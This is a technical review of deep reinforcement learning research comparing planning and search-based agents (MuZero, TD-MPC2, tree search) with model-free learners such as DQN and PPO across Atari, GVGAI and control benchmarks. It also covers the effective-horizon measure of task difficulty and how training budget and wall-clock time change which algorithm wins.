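*Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014) reported that planning agents scored far higher on Atari than DQN, the best real-time player at the time. But the planners used information that human players don't have and were orders of magnitude too slow to play in real time.

Guo and colleagues then trained neural networks on the planners' play. These networks could play in real time without search and still outperformed DQN, so the lack of search during play does not fully explain DQN's lower scores.

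Rodriguez Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, compared planners with DQN and A2C on eight GVGAI games. They trained each learner for one million frames on the first level of each game and took the planners' scores from an earlier study. The genetic planner evolves sequences of moves in the simulator, and Iterative Width looks for states where some fact about the game is new. DQN+ adds two later improvements to DQN. Bold marks the best score.

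| Game | Genetic planner | MCTS | Iterative Width | DQN | DQN+ | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliens | **80.4** | 72.6 | 80.2 | 75 | 74 | 77 |
| Wait For Breakfast | **1** | 0.4 | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |
| Frogs | **1** | −0.4 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missile Command | 2.6 | −3 | 6.8 | 5 | **8** | 5 |
| Seaquest | 435 | 638 | 225 | 600 | 800 | **1,200** |
| Boulder Dash | 3.4 | **16.4** | 8.8 | 2.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
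| Zelda | 3.4 | 6.8 | **7.6** | 4.2 | 4.2 | 6 |
| Superman | 157 | **6,699** | 130 | 500 | 0 | 800 |

The best planner beat the best learner on five games, lost on two and tied on one. The five wins came from more than one planner, and MCTS beat A2C on only three games.

In Frogs, the only reward comes from reaching the goal, so the learners had nothing to learn from until they reached it by chance, and apparently they never did. A planner can find the goal by simulating far enough ahead. In Seaquest, which gives rewards along the way, A2C scored almost twice as much as the best planner.

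Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues call this "a case of comparing apples and oranges". The learners had trained for hours on each game but couldn't simulate it, while the planners could simulate any game but had no training. A million frames is also very little practice by Atari standards. The table compares having a simulator with having that much practice, so it doesn't show whether search is a better algorithm.

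A simulator is especially useful on unfamiliar levels. In the 2018 GVGAI learning competition, Perez-Liebana and colleagues compared DQN with a tree-search planner called OLETS on three test levels of one game. DQN won on the first, by 61.5 to 41.7, but that level closely resembled one it had trained on. On the other two, DQN scored −1 and 0.3, while OLETS scored 48.6 and 3.1. OLETS could simulate each level, so it didn't need prior experience with a similar one.

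### MuZero's best and worst Atari games

MuZero has to learn its own simulator. Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with the previous record holder, R2D2, a form of Q-learning whose network has a memory. MuZero scored higher on 42 of 57 games and used fewer frames per game, 20 billion compared with R2D2's 37.5 billion. The table shows some of the largest differences and some of the games on which MuZero failed.

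| Game | Random play | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 42,282 | 243,401 |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 229,497 | 741,813 |
| Zaxxon | 33 | 9,173 | 224,911 | 725,854 |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 408,850 | 72,276 |
| Bank Heist | 14 | 753 | 24,236 | 1,279 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
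| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

In the 2017 comparison, random search had scored higher than MuZero on both Venture and Skiing, with a twentieth of the frames.

On Venture and Montezuma's Revenge, MuZero's problem is probably finding any reward. Its model learns to predict rewards from experience, so if the agent never reaches the first reward, the model doesn't learn to predict one, and the search assigns no value to any simulated future.

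Skiing is different because discounting gives the agent an incentive to delay finishing. With MuZero's γ of 0.997, an agent that has missed five or more gates still gets a better discounted return if it never crosses the line. R2D2 uses the same γ and got almost the same score without search, which suggests that discounting caused MuZero's result.

To test what the model and search contributed, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning and removed the search, keeping the network size and amount of training the same. On Ms. Pac-Man, this version reached the same score as R2D2 but learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. The test covers only one game, and it removed the model's training signal along with the search, so it can't show which of them mattered.

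### How much search adds after training

In Go, a trained MuZero kept improving with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds. It also matched AlphaZero's search, which uses the exact rules. On Atari, the average score rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the network's first choice.

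*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated three roles of search in MuZero: providing the targets that train the policy, choosing the moves that generate training data, and choosing moves at test time. The eight tasks were 9 × 9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two Atari games, Minipacman (a small version of Pac-Man), and three control tasks. The table gives the median score on a scale where 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the full MuZero.

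| Search for training targets | Search for moves in training | Search at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Most of the gain came from search during training. Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright.

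The search also didn't have to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps during training, the policies still did reasonably well, even in Sokoban and Go. Increasing the search at test time to 625 simulations, at least 12 times the usual number, lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points, with Go excluded.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that errors in the learned model limit the value of search on Atari. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by giving trained agents the exact simulator. The score on Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled with 625 simulations, but the simulator also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Across the tasks, the median gain was only about 2 percentage points, so a better model usually helped little.

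The learned values were another source of error. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action instead of favouring those to which the network assigns a high probability. Performance collapsed, even with the exact simulator. The network's training data included little of what follows from low-probability actions, so its values for them were less reliable, and the search chose actions whose values were too high.

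### Planning in continuous control

TD-MPC2, a leading algorithm for simulated robots, depends much more on planning at test time. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, describe how it chooses an action:

1. It draws 512 sequences of actions, each three steps long. Its policy network proposes 24 of them, and the rest are random samples around its current plan.
2. For each sequence, a learned model predicts the rewards, and a value network estimates the return after the third step.
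3. It moves the plan towards the 64 best sequences and samples again, for six rounds in most tasks.
4. It carries out the first action, then repeats the process from the next state, starting with the rest of the old plan.

Spieler and Behnke tested trained agents with and without this planner on eight tasks from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | TD-MPC2 with planner | TD-MPC2 policy alone |
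|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control (return) | 657 | 367 |
| HumanoidBench (return) | 761 | 224 |
| Meta-World (success rate) | 67% | 38% |

The planner made up for a weak policy. BMPC, a 2025 successor, trains the policy to imitate the planner, much as MuZero does. On six image-based control tasks, BMPC's policy scored higher without the planner on two, the same on one and lower on three. The largest drop was from 709 to 625. So a policy that imitates its planner can keep most of the planner's benefit, at least on these tasks.

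Dream-MPC uses a much smaller search, with 15 model predictions per action compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. It takes five action sequences from the policy and adjusts each one in the direction that the model predicts will increase the return. With BMPC's policy, it averaged 725 on the DeepMind Control tasks, against 711 for BMPC with its own planner. With TD-MPC2's weaker policy, it averaged only 433, because a search this small needs good action sequences to start from.

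The results still varied between tasks. Dream-MPC raised the score of BMPC's policy from 2,117 to 4,348 on a task where a humanoid robot reaches for a point. On a button-pressing task, the policy alone always succeeded, but adding Dream-MPC reduced its success rate to 67%. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the button result in particular could be chance.

### Why looking ahead can be easier than learning values

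The rules of chess fit on a page, but no one could write down the value of every position. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) prove in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the rules can also be much simpler than the values in problems with only two actions and a single number as the state.

The state is a binary fraction, such as 0.10110. The first action shifts every digit one place to the left and drops the leading digit. The second action does the same, then adds a small amount that flips a particular digit, such as the fourth. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the leading digit is 1, and a small penalty whenever it uses the second action.

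From 0.10110, the first action leads to 0.0110 and the second to 0.0111. The extra 1 reaches the front four steps from now and earns a reward. The best policy therefore uses the second action whenever the fifth digit is 0.

This is easy to discover by simulating a few steps. But a network that takes the state as a single number has to represent a policy with 32 pieces, because the choice of action changes every 1/32 of the way from 0 to 1, whereas the rules for each action need at most three straight lines. In general, the policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, where H is the discount horizon, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ pieces for γ = 0.99.

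Dong and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth can't get close to the best return here unless its width grows faster than any power of H. Looking ahead k steps divides the number of pieces the value function needs by 2ᵏ.

Randomly generated problems with simple rules can also have complicated optimal policies. In a set designed to fluctuate more, 68.7% had optimal policies with over 1,000 pieces, though in a fully random set only 8.6% had more than 100. On one of these problems, DQN failed to find a near-optimal policy even with 16,384 hidden units. SLBO and MBPO, which use a learned model only to train a policy, also failed. Combining DQN's values with three steps of lookahead through a learned model gave a near-optimal result.

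It is less clear whether ordinary benchmarks have this structure. Four steps of lookahead clearly improved SAC on MuJoCo Humanoid but did little on simpler bodies. Dong and colleagues also tried several harder robot tasks and found none whose best known policy was too complicated for a network to represent. On these tasks, lookahead made SAC learn faster but didn't improve its final performance. Predicting everything that happens on the screen can also be harder than learning the values, if most of it has no effect on the reward.

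### What defeats search

Small errors in a learned model add up. If each predicted step has a 2% chance of a serious mistake, a 10-step plan avoids one 82% of the time, but a 50-step plan does so only 36% of the time. Hamrick and colleagues found that search with the learned model helped slightly on new Minipacman mazes up to 125 simulations, then performance fell sharply. With the exact simulator, performance did not decline until 3,125 simulations.

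With many possible actions, the agent depends on its network's suggestions. With 18 joystick moves, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five moves, and MuZero tries 50. In the earlier example, the search first tried right on the eighth trial because the network gave that move a probability of 0.2. With a probability of 0.01, the first try would come after more than 700 trials, unless the agent added random noise to the probabilities, as MuZero does in training.

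Randomness is a problem for a model that predicts a single future. The original MuZero predicts one next internal state for each action, so it can't consider separately what happens if an enemy turns left or right. Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues blame random enemies for Iterative Width's low score on Boulder Dash. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that later variants of MuZero handle random environments and more complicated actions.

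Rewards may also be too far away for the search to reach. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) note in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* that tree search can do poorly when its depth is limited or rewards are sparse. They trained a network to provide bonus rewards that guide the search. A learned value at the end of each simulated path can also guide it, but only if the agent has already learned which positions lead to the reward.

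### Games with hidden information

Ordinary tree search starts from a known position, but in many games the player doesn't know the position. Suppose a coin lies under a cup. The agent can take 0.6 points, or it can guess heads or tails and win 1 point if it is right. A planner that searches each possibility separately finds a winning guess for each, so it values guessing at 1 point. The true value is 0.5, because the agent must make the same guess in both cases.

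An opponent also makes actions harder to evaluate. In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the agent would make the same bet with a weak hand, so it can't evaluate one hand without considering how it would play the others.

Newer search methods account for hidden information. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) presents Ataraxos, an AI for Stratego, a board game in which each player's pieces are hidden from the other. Ataraxos combines self-play learning with search at test time. The same techniques produced the first superhuman AI for Barrage Stratego, a shorter version, and the strongest AIs for the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) uses search to achieve superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where players see only part of the board.

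Search isn't always necessary in such games, however. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy gradients to train an agent for a strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Comparing the same trained agent with and without search would show more about the value of search than comparing wins by different systems in different games.

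### Is the benefit in the planning or the representation?

Learning a model may help even if the agent never plans with it. A network that predicts rewards and future states has to extract the relevant features of its input, and those features can also make values easier to learn.

Fujimoto and colleagues built MR.Q to test this idea. MR.Q trains an encoder to predict the next state's features, the reward and whether the episode will end. It then learns values and a policy from the encoder's features, much as TD3 does, without search or simulated experience. It did better than TD-MPC2 on the DeepMind Control tasks, but DreamerV3 beat it on Atari.

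When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the prediction objectives and trained the encoder only through the values, performance fell on all four benchmarks, with the average human-normalised Atari score dropping by 0.78. They also prove that if the values are a linear function of fixed features, learning the values directly gives the same answer as calculating them from a learned linear model. In that simple case, a model can help only by producing better features.

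Learned features probably explain part of the success of model-based methods, but they can't explain all of it. When Spieler and Behnke turned off TD-MPC2's planner, its score on the DeepMind Control tasks fell from 657 to 367, although its features stayed the same. In Hamrick and colleagues' experiments, adding search-based training targets to an agent that already used search to collect data raised the median score from 66.7% to 90.3%. Both versions needed a model that could predict several steps ahead, so better features are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

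MR.Q can reach similar scores without planning, at least on common benchmarks. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that search may reliably help only on more complex problems, such as Go.

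## Can a property of the task predict which algorithm will succeed?

A property of a task can predict fairly well how hard it will be for deep reinforcement learning, but is much less useful for predicting which algorithm will win. The most thoroughly tested property is the effective horizon, which measures how much lookahead an agent needs to find the best next action if play is random after the lookahead ends. Simple descriptions of a game, such as whether the player can die, are much weaker predictors.

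### Matching games to agents by their features

In *Matching Games and Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* (2016), Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues looked for features that would show which agent suits which GVGAI game. They ran 23 agents 25 times on each of 49 games. All the agents could use the game's simulator, and none used deep reinforcement learning.

A clustering algorithm sorted the games into four groups using 14 features taken from the game descriptions, such as the share of objects that are harmful. Knowing whether the player has an action button and whether the player can die was enough to tell the groups apart.

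They then grouped the games again, this time by which agents won them:

| Group | Games | Best agent | Games on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for most agents | 7 | adrienctx (MCTS) | 3 |
| Winnable with good lookahead | 13 | NovTea (Iterative Width) | 3 |
| Winnable with good lookahead, especially by MCTS | 7 | roskvist (MCTS) | 3 |
| Hard for every agent | 22 | NovTea (Iterative Width) | 8 |

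Even within a group of similar games, the best agent came first on fewer than half of them.

The grouping of games by features and the grouping by agent performance agreed on only 40.8% of the games. Unrelated groupings of the same sizes would agree on about 32% if the largest groups were paired, so the features were of little use for predicting which agents would do well. Bontrager and colleagues also tried to predict the performance groups from the features with a decision tree, but gave up because the tree seemed to be memorising the games.

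A simple rule based on the features still helped. It used adrienctx when the player had an action button and could die, and NovTea otherwise. This combination won 695 of 1,225 plays, compared with 637 for NovTea alone and 496 for adrienctx alone. But Bontrager and colleagues chose the rule using the same 49 games, so its success doesn't show that it would work on new ones. (A later section covers a recommender called JumpStart.)

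The explanation of the groups is more informative than the features. The easy games need only a few steps of lookahead and tend to reward each correct action. Many of the hard ones have huge maps or give no reward for a long time. In CamelRace, the player wins just by holding right for long enough, which is obvious to a person but difficult for a tree search that can't look ahead as far as the finish. This suggests that how far ahead an agent has to look might be a better predictor than the features.

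### When random play points to the best action

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measured this distance on 155 tasks. Their dataset, BRIDGE, has 67 tasks from Atari, 55 from Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with doors, keys and mazes. All are deterministic, so the same actions always have the same results. They listed every state an agent could reach in each task, up to a limit of 100 million, which let them calculate the best possible return and the exact value of every action.

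BRIDGE cuts its tasks to between 10 and 200 steps to keep the lists manageable. In most of the Atari tasks, a step lasts half a second. Some tasks are the same game cut at different lengths, including eight versions each of Breakout and Freeway, so BRIDGE contains fewer than 155 independent examples.

Surprisingly, in 104 of the tasks, an agent can play perfectly if it knows, for each action, the average return from taking that action and then playing randomly. It only has to take the action with the highest average at every step.

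In the two-move game from the first section, opening left always pays 1, and opening right pays 2 only if the second move is also right. Replacing the 2 with another reward can change whether random play points to the best opening:

| Reward for right, then right | Average after opening left | Average after opening right | Opening with the higher average | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | Right | Right |
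| 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 | Left | Right |

With a reward of 3, the agent opens right and then chooses right again, which is optimal. With a reward of 1.5, it opens left and gets 1 when it could have had 1.5, because a random second move after opening right misses the reward half the time and lowers that opening's average to 0.75. With the original reward of 2, both openings average 1. The property fails there too, because it requires every action with the highest average to be optimal, and opening left is not.

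Looking two moves ahead solves all three versions, because the agent can compare the four complete games. Longer tasks may need much more lookahead. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a task in which one first move gives a reward of 0.75 immediately, while another leads to a reward of 1 only if the agent makes every remaining move correctly. With ten moves and two actions, random play after the better first move succeeds once in 512 attempts on average, for an average reward of only about 0.002. To choose correctly, the agent has to look ahead to the end of the game.

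### How lookahead and random play combine into one number

Laidlaw and colleagues designed an algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy) to exploit this property. It has two settings, the lookahead depth k and the number of random trials m, and works as follows:

1. Starting from the current step, try every possible sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, play at random until the episode ends. Do this m times and average the returns.
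3. Find the sequence with the highest average and fix its first action.
4. Move on one step and repeat, replaying the fixed actions from the start each time, until every action in the episode is fixed.

With A possible actions there are Aᵏ sequences, so each decision takes m · Aᵏ episodes. An episode of T steps has T decisions, and every trial episode is also T steps long, so GORP uses this many steps in total:

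T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A m

For each k, m is the smallest number of trials that gives GORP at least a 50% chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is the smallest H across all values of k.

For example, suppose a task has four actions and GORP needs k = 2 and m = 16. Then H = 2 + log₄ 16 = 4. Each decision takes 4² × 16 = 256 episodes, the same number needed to try every sequence of four actions once. If the task lasts ten steps, GORP needs 25,600 steps in total. Trying half of all the ten-action sequences would take about 5.2 million steps.

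The two parts of H measure different difficulties. When k is large, random play is misleading and the agent has to look further ahead. When m is large, the differences between actions are hard to detect, often because random play almost never reaches a reward.

If the only reward is for reaching a goal, k is always 1, because random play has some chance of reaching the goal after a good action and none after a fatal mistake. Every MiniGrid task has this reward structure, which accounts for 33 of the 104 tasks with k = 1. Such tasks can still be hard. In the BRIDGE version of Montezuma's Revenge, random play finds the reward so rarely that the estimated effective horizon is 8.2, even though k = 1. With 18 actions and episodes of 15 steps, GORP could need about 4 trillion environment steps.

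Delaying a reward does not by itself increase the effective horizon. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, moving all the rewards to the end of the episode leaves the effective horizon unchanged, because each random trial runs to the end anyway. Episode length therefore plays a different role here than in the variance argument for evolution strategies, where long episodes make policy gradients noisier.

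### How well the effective horizon predicts success

Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO and DQN on every task for up to 5 million steps. They ran each algorithm five times at each of two settings, and counted a task as solved if the median run with the better setting found an optimal policy. PPO solved 95 tasks and DQN solved 117.

The property on its own already predicts a good deal about PPO:

| Is it optimal to act greedily on random play's values? | PPO solved the task | PPO did not |
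|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the tasks with the property and 29% of those without it. Most of the 24 tasks with the property that PPO failed to solve are ones like Montezuma's Revenge and the larger mazes, where random play seldom finds the reward. In the 15 tasks without the property that PPO solved, a few steps of lookahead were generally enough to correct random play's values.

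Success here means perfect play, which is a much stricter standard than scoring well on a benchmark. On the longest version of Freeway, PPO scored 24 out of a possible 25 and still counted as failing.

The full effective horizon also accounts for m. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with four earlier ways of estimating how much experience a task requires. The rank correlations below show how well each estimate ordered the solved tasks by the number of steps needed to solve them (1 is a perfect match). The percentages show how often each estimate correctly predicted whether the algorithm would solve a task.

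| Estimate based on | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Correct, PPO | Correct, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | **0.81** | **0.74** | **86%** | **86%** |
| Lookahead that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 75% | 85% |
| Random episodes needed to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 72% | 85% |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 67% | 77% |
| Episode length and number of actions only | 0.24 | 0.15 | 63% | 76% |

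The effective horizon was clearly the best estimate for ranking tasks by difficulty, and it did this about as well as using one deep reinforcement-learning algorithm's results to predict the other's. Its advantage was much smaller when predicting whether DQN would succeed. Always guessing success would be right 75% of the time, and two of the older estimates were right 85% of the time. Each estimate used the cut-off that worked best on these same tasks, so the percentages would probably be lower on new ones.

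The estimated number of steps was typically wrong by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. Both errors are large, but the estimate that ignored later rewards was typically wrong by a factor of around 100,000.

Predicting the effect of changing a task is a harder test of the measure. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with extra rewards for useful steps, such as opening doors. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the older lookahead estimate had a higher correlation, 0.70.

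The effective horizon is least accurate on tasks where an agent can reuse a skill. On a 15-second version of Pong, it predicted that training would take about 5 billion steps. GORP took 84 million, PPO 141,000 and DQN 97,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO and DQN learned to hit the ball once and reused this skill throughout the game, whereas GORP has to work out every step separately.

Calculating the effective horizon before choosing an algorithm is also impractical. Laidlaw and colleagues first had to tabulate all of a task's states, and building and analysing the largest tables took about five days on up to 128 processor threads. Anyone with such a table can calculate the optimal policy without reinforcement learning. The measure is therefore more useful for explaining results than for choosing an algorithm.

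### Extending the measure to random environments

GORP produces a fixed list of actions, which works only if the environment responds the same way every time. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) removed this restriction in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*. They made each BRIDGE task random by adding a 25% chance at every step that it would repeat the agent's previous action.

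After this change, acting greedily on the values of random play still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return in more than half of the tasks.

Their new algorithm, SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning), replaces GORP's averages with a neural network. For each step of the episode, it does the following:

1. Play many episodes, using the policy learned so far for the earlier steps and random moves from the current step onwards.
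2. Train a network on these episodes to predict the return of random play from each state and action.
3. Improve the predictions with k − 1 rounds of Q-learning updates, each of which looks one step further ahead.
4. Choose the action with the highest predicted value in each state, and move on to the next step.

The network can generalise between similar states, so SQIRL does not need to visit the same state repeatedly.

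Laidlaw and colleagues also defined the effective horizon without reference to GORP, as the smallest value over all k of

k + log_A(1/Δ²)

Here Δ is the smallest gap between the value of the best action and that of the next best, after k − 1 rounds of lookahead updates and with returns scaled to between 0 and 1. The gap is squared because halving it means that detecting it takes about four times as many samples. With four actions, k = 1 and a gap of 1/8, the effective horizon is 1 + log₄ 64 = 4.

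SQIRL solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed. Because SQIRL gathers data only through random moves, these results support the idea that deep reinforcement learning succeeds largely on tasks where random exploration provides enough information.

### Does it explain why PPO and DQN differ?

The effective horizon gives one number per task, which applies equally to every algorithm. It can't predict a winner unless the algorithms respond to that number differently. Three BRIDGE tasks with similar effective horizons show how much this leaves out:

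| Task | Effective horizon | Predicted steps | PPO's steps | DQN's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Climber (15 seconds) | 3.9 | 5.1 million | 65,000 | **5,000** |
| SimpleCrossing (maze with walls) | 3.6 | 6.3 million | **76,500** | 234,000 |
| LavaCrossing (maze with lava) | 3.7 | 7.8 million | **126,000** | 1,800,000 |

DQN was 13 times as fast as PPO on Crazy Climber but took 14 times as long as PPO on LavaCrossing, a maze where touching lava ends the episode. Replacing the walls of a very similar maze with lava hardly changed the effective horizon, but DQN took almost eight times as long.

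The lookahead depth k is more informative about the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues list the results for every task in an appendix, and sorting the tasks by whether k = 1 gives these totals:

| Is it optimal to act greedily on random play's values? | Both solved it | Only DQN | Only PPO | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (104 tasks) | 78 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| No (51 tasks) | 15 | 17 | 0 | 19 |

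PPO and DQN solved almost the same tasks when the results of random play indicated the best action. When those results were misleading, DQN solved 32 tasks and PPO solved 15.

A separate table of final scores in the appendix contradicts some of these results, but the pattern holds there too. DQN's final score was higher than PPO's on 12 of the 17 tasks in the second row that only DQN solved, and on none of the seven in the first row.

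A possible explanation comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' analysis of two simplified algorithms, one resembling policy gradients and the other Q-learning. They proved that the effective-horizon bound limits how much data the Q-learning version needs for any k, but proved this for the policy-gradient version only when k = 1.

The two-move game with a top reward of 1.5 shows why k could matter. A policy gradient that starts from random play begins to favour opening left. Q-learning learns from the same random games to open right, because its targets use only the best second move.

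PPO can recover once it goes right on the second move more than two thirds of the time, because opening right is then better on average. Before that, though, it may open right so rarely that it has few chances to learn the second move. This would explain why PPO failed more often on tasks with misleading random play but still solved 15 of them.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not set out to test this explanation, and other differences between the algorithms could produce the same pattern. DQN has a replay memory and explores differently, and they tried only two settings per algorithm. Their measure of success may also have favoured DQN. A run counted as successful once it achieved the best possible return in an evaluation, and DQN's choices can change abruptly during training, which may give it more chances to find a perfect sequence of actions.

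The explanation also can't account for PPO's wins, such as on LavaCrossing, because k is 1 in those cases. BRIDGE has no results for evolution strategies or genetic algorithms, so it can't show whether the effective horizon predicts when they do well.

### Varying one difficulty at a time

The BRIDGE tasks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of k. Diagnostic suites such as bsuite, MDP Playground and SEGAR instead use artificial tasks to test particular difficulties separately, for example by making a reward rarer while leaving the rest of the task unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues object that these suites provide no mathematical explanation of why one task is harder than another, and that their tasks are less realistic than Atari or Procgen.

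But a task of this kind could test the explanation for DQN's advantage. In a longer version of the two-move game, changing only the size of the final reward would determine whether the opening that scores best when followed by random play is also the optimal one. The states, actions, episode length and chance of finding the reward would stay the same. If DQN's lead over PPO appeared only when the two openings differed, that would be much stronger evidence for the explanation than the totals from BRIDGE.

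## How much of the difference comes from budget, tuning and chance?

Budget, tuning and chance explain a large part of the difference, although no single percentage applies to every comparison. A different training budget or different hyperparameters can change which algorithm wins, and chance alone can produce a narrow win or a tally like the one in the 13-game Atari comparison. Some large gaps remain after accounting for all three, mostly in experiments where researchers changed one part of an agent and kept the rest the same.

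### The amount of experience

The traditional Atari budget of 200 million frames is about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. A newer benchmark, Atari 100k, has 26 games and allows 100,000 agent steps on each, which is 400,000 frames, or less than two hours of play.

*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) compared DQN and six of its variants at both budgets. Dueling DQN estimates the value of a state and the advantage of each action in separate parts of the network. Prioritised replay samples stored steps with large errors more often. C51, QR-DQN and IQN learn the distribution of possible returns. The table gives human-normalised scores at 100,000 steps.

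| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | **0.317** | 0.034 |
| Dueling DQN | **0.230** | 0.292 | **0.076** |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| QR-DQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |

The three algorithms that learn distributions of returns were the strongest at 200 million frames, but at 100,000 steps each had less than half of dueling DQN's median score, and IQN barely beat the original DQN. Double DQN and C51 had slightly higher mean scores than dueling DQN at 100,000 steps, but the differences were only about one standard error.

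Learning a distribution of returns plausibly takes more data than learning only their average, because there is more to learn. Korkmaz shows that if two actions differ in average value by ε, an error of ε in one action's distribution can swap their order. Learning a distribution over k possible returns to that accuracy takes about k/ε² samples. This is a worst case, since many errors would leave the order unchanged.

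Korkmaz also proves that rankings can reverse as data increase, using a simplified setting in which values are weighted sums of fixed features. The theorem concerns *regret*, the total return an agent loses during learning compared with the best policy. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and episode length, regret after K episodes grows like

d√K + √d · I · K

where d is the number of features and I measures how badly they fit the problem. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and the second is the cost of features that can't represent the right values.

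Suppose a small model has d = 10 and √d · I = 0.2, while a large one has d = 100 and √d · I = 0.02. After 40,000 episodes, the formula gives a total of 10,000 for the small model and 20,800 for the large one. After 4 million, it gives 820,000 for the small model and 280,000 for the large one. The small model is ahead, with the lower total, until about 250,000 episodes. After that, its poor fit adds more to its total than slow learning adds to the large model's.

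The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, which learn their own features. Its lower bounds apply only to the hardest problems in each class, and it doesn't predict where a crossover would happen on Atari. The theorem makes a reversal unsurprising, but the evidence that one happened comes from the experiments.

In the 100,000-step experiments, Korkmaz gave every algorithm the settings from DrQ, an agent that adds image augmentation to dueling DQN. These settings may suit dueling DQN better than the other algorithms, so part of its lead could come from tuning.

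### Steps, computation and hours

Counting environment steps ignores how long each step takes. *FlashSAC* divides training time into time spent on the environment and time spent on the algorithm, so the total is roughly

number of steps × (environment time per step + learning time per step)

Suppose an off-policy method needs 1 million steps and spends 10 milliseconds learning from each. An on-policy method needs 10 million steps but spends only 0.1 milliseconds on each. The winner depends on what the comparison counts:

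| Measure | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | **1 million** | 10 million |
| Time spent learning | 2.8 hours | **17 minutes** |
| Total time, 0.01 ms per simulator step | 2.8 hours | **18 minutes** |
| Total time, 50 ms per simulator step | **17 hours** | 139 hours |

The two methods take equally long when a simulator step takes 1 millisecond. With a faster simulator, the on-policy method finishes sooner even though it needs ten times as much data.

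In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with six seeds each. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally needed fewer steps to reach a good policy, but PPO often took less wall-clock time. On a task where a robotic finger spins an object, ranking the same training runs by steps and by time gave opposite orders.

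PPO collected experience from 2,048 environments in parallel, while SAC and TD-MPC2 used one each. These are common configurations, but differences in the results could come from the algorithms, from running environments in parallel, or from both. The graphs of wall-clock time also highlight the best of the six runs, which may be much faster than a typical one.

Giving SAC parallel environments may not make it train as fast as PPO. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) reports that SAC matched PPO's return on legged robots in massively parallel simulation but still took longer. SAC also needed larger networks, more updates per step and a learning rate about ten times smaller. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), SAC had the highest interquartile mean, 0.904 against 0.749 for the paper's on-policy method, but the on-policy method trained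 13 to 48 times faster.

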